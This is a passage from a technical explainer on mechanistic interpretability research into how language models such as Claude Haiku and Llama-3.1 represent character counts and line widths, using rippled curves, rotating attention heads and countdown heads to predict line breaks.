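$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}},$$

where $k_n$ is the frequency of the $n$th component. On an open range each frequency appears once instead of in a pair, and the waves need not complete whole cycles. If the association fades slowly, the components complete about half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on. Plots of two components against each other match the predicted curves for word embeddings, and similar shapes appear inside language models.

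The half-cycle component is nearly straight, which helps explain why a linear probe can be accurate on a rippled curve. It has the same shape as one coordinate of the semicircle in the earlier example, where regression reached an $R^2$ of 0.985. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for periodic quantities, a linear probe can recover the position more accurately as it reads more waves.

This account produces ripples without any shortage of dimensions. The theorems assume enough dimensions to reproduce all of $M^\star$, and the higher waves are there because the co-occurrences contain them. Ringing is another matter. In that setting the similarities between word vectors simply reproduce the co-occurrence pattern (before subtracting the mean), and an exponential falls steadily without rising again. Even cutting off the higher waves may not create a rebound. If the association reaches far around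 a circle, the waves' contributions to the similarity fall approximately as $1, \tfrac14, \tfrac19$ and so on, and the sum

$$\cos\theta + \tfrac14\cos2\theta + \tfrac19\cos3\theta + \dots$$

decreases all the way from 0° to 180°, however many terms it includes. A curve can therefore have ripples and no ringing. A clear rebound requires the first few waves to have similar strengths, which happens when each value should resemble only a small part of the range. Haiku's ringing thus points to a similarity peak that is narrow compared with the line.

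One surprising experiment supports the symmetry account. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from Wikipedia's word statistics, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words and embeddings of 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also an ordinary verb.) They explain this by pointing out that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so each month's place in the year can be recovered from the other words it appears with. Adding a few strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but adding number words, which are not seasonal, was not.

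To formalize this, they treat the time of year as a hidden variable $t$. Each word $i$ has its own season $t_i$ and becomes more or less frequent as $t$ approaches or leaves it:

$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big).$$

The co-occurrence of any two seasonal words then depends only on the difference between their seasons. The leading eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow with the number of seasonal words, so removing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes the leading eigenvectors.

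Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the result to other kinds of symmetry in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. A *group* is a set of transformations, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone. They prove that if the co-occurrences stay the same under a group's transformations, the group determines the basic patterns in the embedding, and only the strength of each pattern depends on the text. For rotations around a circle, these patterns are sine and cosine waves.

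They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Musicians can shift a chord up or down, or invert it, and these operations form a group. Averaging the chords' co-occurrences to fit this symmetry still captured 82% of their variation, and the leading components arranged the chords in the circle of fifths, as predicted. For stars and constellations, the transformations are rotations of a sphere, and the corresponding wave-like patterns are called spherical harmonics. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in the activations of five of seven language models for 188 objects in the sky, in the predicted order from smooth to detailed.

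The extension does not cover the character count. The symmetries in its theorems can carry any value to any other, as a rotation carries any month to any other month. Character counts lack this symmetry because a line has a beginning, so the first character cannot be shifted backwards. The treatment of open ranges by Karkada and colleagues comes closer, but it still assumes that only the distance between two values matters. Widening violates this assumption, since counts of 10 and 20 are easier to tell apart than counts of 110 and 120. Spacing the counts unevenly on a stretched scale might restore the symmetry. For unevenly spaced words, such as the names of US states on a map, the researchers calculate the result numerically and find only approximate waves.

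A deeper problem is that no token means "42 characters into the line". "April" and the name of a star each have an entry in the co-occurrence matrix, but a character count does not. Karkada and colleagues mention Haiku's line-break curve as a motivating example, but their experiments concern words for times and places. Storan and colleagues add that applying theorems about word embeddings to language model activations rests on an empirical premise, not a proof.

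The hidden-variable version is unlikely to avoid this problem. It needs only words whose frequency depends on the variable, but in wrapped prose the position in the line has little to do with the meaning of the text. The same words turn up at 40 characters as at 60, apart from effects such as long words being less likely to fit near the end. Newlines depend on position much more strongly, but mostly through the number of characters remaining. These word statistics could hardly put the counts in order, and the model has to calculate the count from token lengths anyway.

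A more general form of symmetry may carry over. Documents have many different widths, so in most of them the model should make nearly the same predictions at two counts a few characters apart, and how much the predictions differ may depend mainly on the distance between the counts. If training makes vectors similar when their uses are similar, the count vectors should form approximate waves even without co-occurring words. GPT-2's position vectors support this idea, since they form a helix and show ringing even though positions are not words. But GPT-2 learns each position's vector directly, while Haiku has to assemble each count's vector from the outputs of attention heads.

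### Could PCA have created the waves?

The remaining objection is to the researchers' use of PCA, which tends to find waves in any data that change smoothly, even if the system that produced the data contains nothing wavelike. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a paper by Shinn that demonstrated such "phantom oscillations" in the kinds of signals that neuroscientists record. They warn that very different datasets can give similar components, so the components alone are not enough to tell what produced them.

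*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), an interpretability paper on networks trained on arithmetic and nuclear physics, summarizes how to recognize these phantoms. Each principal component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more of the variance. Haiku's count curve largely fits this description, because pure waves closely match its principal components. The Fourier fit and the helix in the PCA plots are therefore weak evidence of anything special about the model.

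In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analyze a well-known case in which the curve has no deeper meaning. They took the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005 and measured the distance between two members by the share of votes on which they disagreed. A three-dimensional map of the members showed two horseshoes, one for each party. Position along a horseshoe largely followed political ideology, which runs from left to right and is not itself curved.

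Their model explains how the horseshoe arises. Members of one party stand at evenly spaced points on a line from 0 to 1. Each bill has a random cut-off point on the same line, and members on one side vote yes while those on the other vote no. The researchers convert the distance $d$ between two members into a dissimilarity $1 - e^{-d}$, which is accurate for close neighbors and levels off for distant ones. The leading components of the resulting matrix are approximately a sine wave that completes a little more than half a cycle along the line and a cosine wave that completes about one. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe.

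The first six components hold about 88% of the total, according to the formula that Diaconis and colleagues derive for the size of each component. Smoothness alone can concentrate most of the variance in a few components, so the 95% for Haiku's averages is less remarkable than it looks.

The voting model also contains the best answer to the objection, however. Treat each member's 669 votes as a vector of pluses and minuses. Two members who disagree on a share $d$ of the votes have a cosine similarity of

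$$\cos = 1 - 2d,$$

which falls in a straight line from 1 for identical members to −1 for the two extremes. It turns negative but never rises again, although the same data give a horseshoe. A PCA artifact of this kind produces waves in the components without any rebound in the similarities. Haiku's count vectors do have a rebound, and it appears in the cosine similarities, which require no PCA.

Nor can PCA bend a straight line, because it only chooses new axes. In neuroscience, extra components can arise from combining recordings that are slightly out of step. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron $i$ follows the same signal $z(t)$ with its own strength $a_i$, but experimenters record the neurons in different sessions, with a small time shift $\tau_i$ for each:

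$$y_i(t) = a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

The signal has one dimension, but the shifts add a second component that follows its rate of change. This cannot happen in the same way in Haiku, because all coordinates of an activation come from the same token. An error in the count moves the whole vector along the curve.

Averaging over such errors also tends to hide ringing rather than create it. Suppose the model's estimates are normally distributed around the true count with a standard deviation of five characters. A wave that repeats every 150 characters then keeps 98% of its amplitude in the averages, one that repeats every 30 characters keeps 58%, and one that repeats every 15 keeps only 11%. Averaging therefore acts much like the tapered weights in the table, which reduce ringing, and fast waves may be stronger on individual tokens than in the averages.

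The ringing in probes and decoders is further evidence, because neither of them comes from PCA. They are not independent of each other, though, since both depend on the same activations. A probe for a count of 60 is also trained to respond narrowly around 60, and a narrow response has to ring if only a few directions carry a usable signal about the count. This may be why six components hold only 82% of the variance of the probes' weights, compared with 95% for the averages, since the probes give more weight to faint, fast waves.

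The decoders are more convincing evidence, because the dictionary learned them without knowing the character counts and with no reward for telling neighboring counts apart. They have to reconstruct the activations, so they follow the geometry of the curve. Together with the averages, they make it very likely that the ringing is in Haiku's activations and not just in the analysis. But this evidence does not establish why the ringing is there, because any process that gave the curve a narrow similarity peak and only a few strong waves would have produced the same pattern.

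## Comparing position with line width by rotation

At 42 characters, a 50-character line is almost full and a 100-character line is less than half full, so Haiku has to compare the count with the line width. The count is available at the current token and the width at earlier newlines. The boundary heads connect the two by rotating the count curve to align with a similar curve for the width.

### A second curve on the newline tokens

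Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 logistic probes for line width at newline tokens, the same number as for character count. The directions of each set of probes trace a curve.

The researchers used the aluminum prompt to find the head that connects the curves. The prompt's attribution graph has direct edges from features on the previous newline to features that predict a newline. In the attention behind those edges, the most important feature at the previous newline represents line widths of 40 to 60 characters, and the most important feature at the current token fires for counts of 35 to 50. The count range is slightly below the width range, as it should be in a head that detects an approaching limit.

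To test the head on all values at once, the researchers multiplied the count probes by its query weights $W_Q$ and the width probes by its key weights $W_K$. They then compared every count with every width:

| Where the probes are compared | Highest cosine similarity | Best match for a given count |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | About 0.25 | The same width |
| After the boundary head's QK map | About 1 | A slightly larger width |
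| After the QK map of a random head in the same layer | Almost no structure | None |

The head therefore attends to the newline when the count is slightly below the width. One map works for every width in the plots, from 40 to 150. The researchers note that, because the OV map is separate, the same comparison works for other separators, such as double newlines or vertical bars.

Other heads in Haiku also change similarities sharply. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes one that compares places. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a mean cosine similarity of 0.17. The head's query and key weights change this to −0.47, so the head attends less to cities that belong to the country.

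The value of 1 should not be taken too literally, because it depends on the coordinates inside a head, which are partly arbitrary. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a head's scores stay the same if an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ transforms its queries and $\Lambda^{-\top}$ transforms its keys. For example, if a query and a key both equal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, their cosine similarity is 1. Multiplying the query's first coordinate by 10 and its second by 0.1, and doing the reverse to the key, keeps their dot product at 1 but lowers their cosine similarity to 0.02. Dot products and attention weights are safer evidence because these transformations don't change them, and Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much the heads attend to newlines.

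Multiplying probes by $W_Q$ and $W_K$ alone may also omit part of the score. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with a token's position in the text, so the score also depends on the number of tokens between the query token and the key token.

### Why a line fails and a circle works

Suppose that the model stored the count $c$ along one direction and the width $k$ along another. A linear map could only rescale them, so the score would be

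$$s = a\,c\,k$$

for some constant $a$. At a count of 45, a width of 50 would score $2250a$ and a width of 100 would score $4500a$. With a positive $a$, the head would attend most strongly where the line has the most room left. With a negative $a$, the score would fall as the line filled up. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a one-dimensional code offers no natural threshold.

This is correct for a head that has only the two numbers. But if both tokens also have a constant component, such as one that marks newlines, a head can compute $\beta(c-k)$. Softmax could then turn the difference into a threshold by comparing it with another token's score. A straight line plus a constant could therefore detect the boundary in principle, but to react to a change of one or two characters, $\beta$ would have to be around 1. The score would then range over more than 100 units, which again requires very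 long vectors.

On a circle, the score has a peak and the vectors stay the same length. Let each character correspond to an angle $\omega$, and let the head turn the count curve forward by $\varepsilon$ characters. The query and key are

$$q = \big(\cos\omega(c+\varepsilon),\ \sin\omega(c+\varepsilon)\big), \qquad \kappa = \big(\cos\omega k,\ \sin\omega k\big),$$

and their dot product is

$$q\cdot\kappa = \cos\big(\omega(k-c-\varepsilon)\big).$$

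The score depends only on the number of characters remaining, $k-c$, and is highest when that number equals the offset $\varepsilon$. A count of 45 in a 50-character line gives the same score as a count of 95 in a 100-character line.

With $\omega = 2.4°$, the circle goes around once in 150 characters. This rate is close to the average turns of 1.8 to 1.9 degrees per character that T-Tech measured in the first two principal components of the curves in open models. The table uses an offset of five characters. Its last column averages three waves that complete one, two and three cycles, as in the idealized six-dimensional curve from the argument about resolution.

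| Characters remaining | Score with one wave | Score with three waves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 35 | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| 55 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 80 | −1 | −0.33 |

The single wave's peak is so broad that the score drops by only 0.02 five characters away. A head can compensate by multiplying all its scores by a constant, but the constant would have to be about 46 to reduce the newline's weight at that distance to about 37% of its peak value, before softmax normalizes the weights. With three waves, a constant of 10 is enough. Near the peak, each wave falls in proportion to the square of its frequency, so their average falls about $(1+4+9)/3 \approx 4.7$ times as fast as the slowest wave alone. The slow waves are still necessary because the fastest repeats every 50 characters, so it gives the same score with 5 characters remaining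 as with 55.

Heads that attend to a fixed position in a text can work similarly. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) constructs a head that attends to the previous token. All its keys start identical, and each query is a rotated copy of the key. Rotary encoding then rotates the keys by position, so only the key one place back lines up with the query. The construction uses one of the highest available frequencies, which lowers the attention to every other token. The rotation built into the architecture tracks position in tokens, so to track characters Haiku has to learn both the curves and the rotation between them.

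### Sliding a curve along itself

A boundary head with an offset needs a linear map that moves every point along the count curve by the same number of characters, $\varepsilon$. On a circle, this map is a rotation. On a curve made of several waves, the map rotates points in each wave's plane by a different angle, $\omega\varepsilon$ for the slowest wave, $2\omega\varepsilon$ for the next, and so on.

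Most bent curves have no such map. In six dimensions, where a linear map sends six independent vectors determines the whole map. A curve through 150 counts has 149 steps from one count to the next. Six of these steps can fix the map, which must then also produce the other 143.

The requirement nearly forces the curve to consist of waves. If a matrix $A$ moves each point $\phi(c)$ to the next, then $\phi(c) = A^c\,\phi(0)$, and every coordinate is a sum of waves that may also grow or shrink as $c$ increases. For the vectors to keep roughly the same length over a long range, the waves must keep a steady amplitude. The ripples may therefore be useful for comparing counts as well as for packing them.

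To match each count with the same width (an offset of zero), a head only needs a linear map from one curve to the other, and the curves can have any shape as long as such a map exists. Only heads that match at a nonzero offset also need a curve that a linear map can shift along itself.

Because of this widening, a fixed rotation shifts different counts by different numbers of characters. Suppose the curve turns 3 degrees per character around a count of 40 but only 2 degrees around 120. A rotation of 15 degrees then moves the match by five characters near 40 and by seven or eight near 120, so the head would respond earlier in wide lines. Gurnee and colleagues report each head's offset as an average over all counts, which would hide this drift. The drift can't be extreme, since pure waves capture almost as much of the curve's variance as its principal components do.

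### Softmax and the echoes

The scores ring because the curves do. In the three-wave example, the score falls to −0.44 at 35 characters remaining and rises back to zero at 55. Gurnee and colleagues see similar ringing in Haiku's QK products and write that softmax makes the model robust to it.

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a difference between two scores becomes a ratio between their attention weights. If the head multiplies its scores by 10, a newline at the echo has about 1/22,000 of the unnormalized weight it would have at the peak. Negative scores reduce attention further, so the dips in the ringing are harmless.

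However, softmax only compares tokens within one text. In evenly wrapped prose, the earlier newlines carry similar widths, so they all reach the echo at about the same time. Unless another token scored higher, the newlines would still split the attention among themselves in the middle of a line, so the head needs something else to attend to there. Luger and colleagues note that a head can implement such a fallback by giving one kind of token higher scores than another. So far they have studied only single pairs of tokens, which cannot reveal this competition.

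The attention that Gurnee and colleagues measured on the newline includes the competition and peaks near the end of the line. But their analysis covers only up to 40 characters remaining, so it would miss an echo beyond that.

### Several heads with different offsets

A head's score falls on both sides of its peak, so two different distances from the end of the line can produce the same amount of attention. One boundary head, head 0, has similar outputs at 5 and 17 characters remaining. If its response is roughly symmetric, the peak must be near 11. This fits the measurements, which show its output changing most between 0 and 10 characters and again between 15 and 20, because a curve is flat at its peak.

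Haiku solves the problem with several boundary heads, each of which turns the curve by a different amount. In the same layer as head 0, head 1's output changes most between 10 and 20 characters remaining and head 2's between 5 and 15, so one head's output can change steeply where another's is flat. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to stereoscopic vision, although the heads usually come in groups of about three rather than pairs. Several layers have such groups, with similar relative offsets.

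The researchers also show three heads that differ in the direction of their shift. One keeps equal counts and widths aligned, another matches counts with larger widths, and the third matches them with smaller ones. Matching smaller widths can be useful because a newline carries the actual length of its line, which is often below the width limit, so the count on a later line can exceed it without exceeding the limit. In the Gettysburg example, the first line ends at 34 characters and the next continues to 40.

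The outputs of the heads add up to a new curve, for the characters remaining. When a head attends to a newline, it copies roughly the same vector $u_h$ each time, and only its attention $A_h$ changes with the characters remaining, $r$. The sum over the heads is

$$\sum_h A_h(r)\,u_h .$$

A single term moves out along a line and back, passing through the same points twice. The sum of several terms with different peaks and directions traces a bent path, on which 5 and 17 characters remaining can occupy different points. The measurements agree with this, since each head's average output is almost one-dimensional, while the sum is a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in the characters remaining space.

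After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted that other heads must supply the curvature, and then found them. This successful prediction supports the geometric account better than a fit to heads they already knew about would.

The researchers also repeated their two interventions on the two-dimensional subspace. Removing this subspace greatly increased the loss only where the next token was a newline. On the last token of the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average activation for eight characters remaining, the true number, with the averages for other numbers, which changed the probability of a newline. These tests have the same weaknesses as those on the count.

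### From characters remaining to a line break

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads activate features that respond to an approaching limit regardless of the next word. Later features also depend on the next word. *Break predictors*, a family that includes the most influential feature in the aluminum graph, fire when the likely next token is longer than the space left. *Break suppressors* fire when the token would just fit, and they lower the probability of a newline.

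To see how the model combines the number of characters remaining, $r$, with the length of the next token, $j$, Gurnee and colleagues looked at activations about 90% of the way through the model. They averaged the activations for each value of $r$ and, separately, for each value of $j$, with both running from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and bend only moderately, probably because the range is so short.

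If both curves were straight, the activation would contain $r\,u + j\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Its projection onto $v-u$ would be $j-r$. The line should break when

$$j - r > 0,$$

so a single flat boundary separates the cases where the token fits from those where it does not. (The paper prints the condition for a break as $i-j\ge 0$, with $i$ for the characters remaining, but that is the condition for the token to fit.) In the aluminum example, eight characters remain. The token " aluminum" has nine characters with its space and falls on one side of the boundary, while " tin" has four and falls on the other.

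It matters more here that the curves are nearly straight than that they are orthogonal. Two straight codes in opposite directions would give the difference directly, and almost any two non-parallel directions would allow a flat boundary. Orthogonality lets other parts of the model use either length without interference from the other.

The researchers used the separating plane from the averages to predict line breaks at individual tokens. It achieved an AUC of 0.91, so a randomly chosen true break scores higher than a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time. Some errors come from using only three dimensions, and some from Haiku's wrong guesses about the next word. The score would be easier to interpret next to a baseline that used only the number of characters remaining, since knowing that a line is nearly full already rules out most non-breaks. The researchers report no intervention on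 this plane, so the last step has less causal evidence than the earlier ones.

They considered a more thorough mechanism, where the model takes the probability of every word that is too long and gives it to the newline. To test this, they compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions on the same text without newlines. The two distributions differed too much for a simple transfer of probability. Some break features do lower the probability of long tokens in general. This helps if the model has predicted the wrong word, because whatever comes next must still fit on the line.

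How the model handles words of several tokens remains unexplained. The first token of a long word may fit on the line even though the whole word does not, so comparing the remaining space with the next token's length would sometimes let the line run over. Gurnee and colleagues expect that the model has another mechanism for such words, but they did not find it.

### Countdown heads in Llama

Dunefsky and colleagues found a closely related mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger open model from Meta. They began with a different task, asking the model to write a sentence with a given number of words that ended in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets of up to 10 words, almost all of its sentences were exactly the right length. At 24 words, the median error was still below four words.

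To locate the target length, they used pairs of prompts that asked for different lengths but the same final word. They stopped the longer sentence where the shorter one would have needed its final word, then patched in activations from the prompt with the shorter target. If the model now favored the final word, those activations were enough to change its target. Patching the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt, had this effect from about layer 4 but almost none after layer 18, so the model must have moved the length from "-word" to later tokens by then.

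Only three heads in layer 18 copied a noticeable amount from that token to the sentence. Head 28 is most active early in the sentence, head 24 becomes active around the middle, and head 30 peaks at the end. Their combined output rises smoothly and is largest just before the target, at every target length tested. Dunefsky and colleagues call them *countdown heads*. They selected the heads by the size of their output and report no ablation of the heads themselves.

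The model isn't told the line width in line breaking, so a task in which it must infer a length is a closer comparison. The researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length (30, 40 or 50 characters), each between backticks, followed by a third. They replaced the activations at the closing backticks of the first two strings with activations from prompts whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the substituted length, with nearly the same accuracy as on a real prompt with shorter strings. The activations at a closing delimiter therefore encode the length of its string, as those at a newline in Haiku encode the length of its line.

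The heads' keys also encode length similarly across tasks. The researchers compared the keys for random strings, DNA sequences and explicit requests for a number of words. Each length in one task had a single best match in another, and the matching lengths were nearly proportional, with $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97. The ratio between matching lengths works like a conversion rate between units, such as characters and words.

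For strings of 5 to 49 characters, the keys at the delimiters and the queries at successive positions each trace a curve. The two curves line up, and the cosine similarities between them oscillate ("ringing"). This comparison is more direct than the one in Haiku because it uses the heads' queries and keys instead of probe directions, but it covers a shorter range.

The offsets only partly match those in Haiku. For heads 24 and 30, each position best matches a length approximately equal to it. Only head 28 is clearly shifted, with earlier positions matching longer strings, which agrees with its activity early in the sentence. This model computes one set of keys for every eight heads, and these three heads share a set, so any difference in offset must come from their query weights.

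If heads 24 and 30 have nearly the same alignment, something else must explain why one becomes active earlier in a sentence. The researchers subtracted the average query and key before comparing them, which removes any constant part of the score. A head with a higher constant score could start attending sooner even if its offset were the same. The tasks could also explain the contrast, since the sentence task involves counting words and the string task involves counting characters. The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore strong for the alignment of two curves but weaker for the spread of offsets that lets Haiku distinguish 5 from 17 characters remaining.

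### Other tasks that use a countdown

Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for other uses of the heads. To build probes that respond to an approaching end, they took the average attention output of layer 18 at a fixed distance from the end of the sentences, such as two words, and subtracted the average at all other positions. They ran these probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and on 5,000 chatbot conversations. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarized the passages with the strongest responses, and the researchers picked out the interesting ones.

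| Text | Where the target length comes from |
|---|---|
| Tweets quoted in news articles | The usual limit of 280 characters |
| DNA sequences | The length of earlier sequences |
| Lists of coin tosses | A number stated earlier in the chatbot's answer |
| SHA-256 hashes | The format, which has 64 hexadecimal characters |
| Haikus | The pattern of 5, 7 and 5 syllables |
| Rounded numbers | The requested number of digits |
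| Tables in plain text | The width of the cells in the row above |

The tweets are the most surprising case because the articles do not mark where a tweet begins, so the model has to recognize from the text that it is inside one before a limit can apply. The DNA example inspired the tests with repeated strings.

For the other tasks, the only evidence is that a probe responded. The probes use the output of the whole attention layer, so heads other than the three may contribute. The examples are hand-picked, and the researchers do not report how often the probes respond where nothing is about to end. Patching the delimiters of table cells, as the researchers did with the strings, would be a natural next test.

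A model can also estimate how much text remains when there is no fixed target. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the number of tokens left in a model's answer. On a set of school math problems, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was off by 37 tokens on average. Predicting the length once, at the end of the question, and then counting down gave an error of 44 tokens, and always guessing the median gave 70. Adding the probe's direction to the activations lengthened the answers, and subtracting it shortened them.

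Unlike a countdown to a known limit, this estimate can rise. In Qwen3-4B, the predicted remaining length jumped by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to revise its answer. At comparable tokens, the prediction fell by about one token. The experiment cannot establish whether the jump reflects a new estimate or just a large probe weight on that word. Merzouk and colleagues did not trace the estimate to particular heads, so it is unknown whether anything like the countdown heads helps produce it.

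## How attention heads build the count, and how it can be misled

The boundary heads work only if the character count already lies on its curve. Haiku builds most of this count in its first two layers, where attention heads combine the lengths of the tokens in the line. Gurnee and colleagues consider this the most complicated mechanism they studied.

### Token lengths in the embedding

Layer 0 receives only the token embeddings, so it has to get each token's length from them. The researchers averaged the embeddings of all tokens with the same number of characters, for lengths from 1 to 14, and applied PCA. The first three components explain 70% of the variance. The lengths lie around a circle in the first two components, and the third component oscillates. Token lengths therefore already form a small rippled curve before any attention head acts.

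Other models represent word length too. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) predicted it by linear regression from the internal representations of six language models, with the highest accuracy in the early layers. But length is hard to separate from a word's other properties, because short words tend to be common function words and long ones rarer content words (*How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, 2026). The average embedding of the shortest tokens therefore also reflects what words like "the" and "and" have in common besides length. Some of the circle's shape could come from frequency or grammar, even if the heads use the circle to read length.

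### Why it takes several heads

A head's attention weights add up to one, so the head computes an average over tokens rather than a sum. Eight tokens of five characters each have the same average length as twenty such tokens. To estimate the character count, the head therefore also needs a rough count of the tokens in the line so far.

Haiku's counting heads use their attention to the last newline to track how many tokens have passed since it. Just after a line break, a counting head puts all its attention on the newline. As the line grows, attention moves to the words, so the newline's share falls.

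One such head can only produce a straight line. Let $A(c)$ be the newline's average share of attention at character count $c$. Let $u$ be the vector that the head writes when it attends only to the newline, and $v$ the average vector that it writes when it attends only to words. The head's average output is then

$$A(c)\,u + \big(1-A(c)\big)\,v = v + A(c)\,(u-v).$$

Every value of this expression lies on the line through $u$ and $v$. A token's embedding is the same at every position, so the mixture of words available to a layer 0 head is, on average, the same at the start of a line as at the end. The head can therefore only shift its attention between the newline and an average word. A head that shifted its attention among three or more kinds of token could trace a curved path.

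As with the boundary heads, the outputs of several counting heads can add up to a curve if the heads stop attending to the newline at different points. Suppose one head shifts its attention from the newline to the words between the third and eighth tokens, and another does so between the tenth and twentieth. The sum of their outputs moves first in the first head's direction, then in the second's. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in Haiku, where each important layer 0 head writes along what looks like a ray and the sum of the outputs bends.

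The number of heads may also help explain why the count curve occupies so few dimensions. Five heads with nearly one-dimensional outputs can span only about five dimensions, and the averages at layer 2 occupy about six. If so, the limit comes partly from how the model assembles the count, not only from competition for space in the residual stream. Nobody has tested this by comparing models with different numbers of counting heads.

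### One head on one line

An *attention sink* is a token that a head attends to by default, usually when it has nothing to copy. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that 60% of all attention in the open model Mistral-7B goes to sinks, with the highest share in the early layers, and concluded that a head contributes nothing while attending to a sink. The counting heads in Haiku also use the newline as a sink, but their output there is informative because they attend to it only near the start of the line.

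The researchers describe one of these heads, L0H1 (head 1 in layer 0), in detail. To find out what it writes, they passed the average embedding for each token length through the head's OV map and compared the result with the 150 probes for the character count. L0H1 attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Its output has three parts:

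- **While it attends to the newline,** it promotes counts from 5 to 20 and suppresses counts from 30 to 80. Three tokens take up about 15 characters on average and rarely more than 30.
- **Once its attention has left the newline,** it promotes a count of about 40, which corresponds to eight tokens of five characters, including spaces.
- **It then corrects for token length.** If the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters, it promotes counts from 10 to 35 and suppresses those above 40. For tokens of five or more characters it does the opposite.

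When the attention is divided between the newline and the words, the output is a mixture in the same proportions.

The other counting heads follow the same pattern with different numbers. If a head attends to the newline for $s$ tokens and can then spread its attention over up to $r$ tokens, its estimate starts at about $4s$ characters and ends at about $4(s+r)$, where 4 is roughly the average token length. For L0H1 this gives 16 characters at first and 32 to 48 later, which roughly matches the detailed description.

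The third line of the aluminum example shows how this works. The following calculation is a simplification, not a measurement. It reduces the head's output to a single number, treats each word with its preceding space as one token, and assumes that the attention leaves the newline in equal steps between the fourth and eighth tokens and falls evenly on all tokens in the line so far. With $A$ for the newline's share and $m$ for the mean length of those tokens, the estimate is

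$$15A + 8m\,(1-A).$$

| Token | Length | Newline's share of attention | Estimate | True character count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| element | 7 | 1 | 15 | 7 |
| with | 5 | 1 | 15 | 12 |
| atomic | 7 | 1 | 15 | 19 |
| number | 7 | 1 | 15 | 26 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.75 | 23 | 29 |
| , | 1 | 0.5 | 28 | 30 |
| also | 5 | 0.25 | 34 | 35 |
| called | 7 | 0 | 42 | 42 |

At "called", the eight tokens average 5.25 characters, slightly above the default of five, so the correction raises the estimate from 40 to 42. The estimate necessarily equals the true count in this example, because eight times the mean length of eight tokens is their total length. If the head attended only to the last four tokens, which average four characters, the estimate would drop to 32 because the short tokens "13" and the comma would have too much weight in the mean.

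The table also shows that L0H1 doesn't track the count early in the line. Its estimate stays at 15 over the first four tokens, while the true count rises from 7 to 26. If the line went on to 80 characters, the estimate would stay near 40. Other heads, whose attention shifts off the newline earlier or later, have to cover those ranges.

It is less clear how a head stays on the newline for several tokens and then leaves it so quickly. The attention scores must also depend on distance, presumably through the model's encoding of token positions. If the newline simply had a fixed advantage in score and each new word took a small share of the attention, a head with 95% of its attention on the newline after four tokens would still have about 90% there after eight. Gurnee and colleagues measured the attention patterns but did not trace them to the QK maps. They found that most of the heads attend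 more to long tokens than to short ones. This may help with counting, since long words would draw attention away from the newline sooner, and the newline's share would reflect characters as well as tokens.

### Accuracy and the second layer

The researchers measured how well the heads count together by adding up their outputs, comparing the sum with the 150 count probes and taking the best match as the estimated count. This estimate had an $R^2$ of 0.93 with the five most important heads of layer 0, and 0.97 with eleven heads from the first two layers. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about 11 characters with five heads and seven to eight with eleven.

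Merely counting tokens does nearly as well as the five heads, whose $R^2$ is 0.93. If token lengths vary independently around a mean of 4.5 characters with a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3, multiplying the number of tokens by 4.5 would give an $R^2$ between 0.92 and 0.94 over the same range. The five heads' score is therefore no evidence that their correction for token length works. The analysis of the OV maps is better evidence, because it shows directly that long and short tokens push the estimate in opposite directions. The eleven heads probably do better than token counting, but the researchers give no token-counting baseline.

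Unlike layer 0 heads, layer 1 heads attend to tokens that already carry a first estimate of their own character count. Passing the layer 0 count probes through the OV maps of layer 1 heads showed that these heads use this estimate as well as the token lengths. Their inputs lie on a curve, so the output of a single head can be curved too. The researchers believe this second round sharpens the count, which is consistent with the narrower similarity peaks they found in later layers.

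The paper does not explain exactly how layer 1 refines the estimate. An estimate stored on an earlier token is out of date because more characters have followed. In the example, the count on "number" is 26, but the line is 16 characters longer by "called". To use the old value, a head would have to move it forward along the count curve. A linear map can do that on a curve made of waves, as it does in the boundary heads, so layer 1 may rely on the same property.

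The improvement from 0.93 to 0.97 does not isolate this effect, because it compares five heads with eleven, and extra layer 0 heads might have raised the score too. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs. This is reasonable because attention matters more for the count, but an MLP contribution a quarter as large as attention's could still matter when one character determines whether a word fits.

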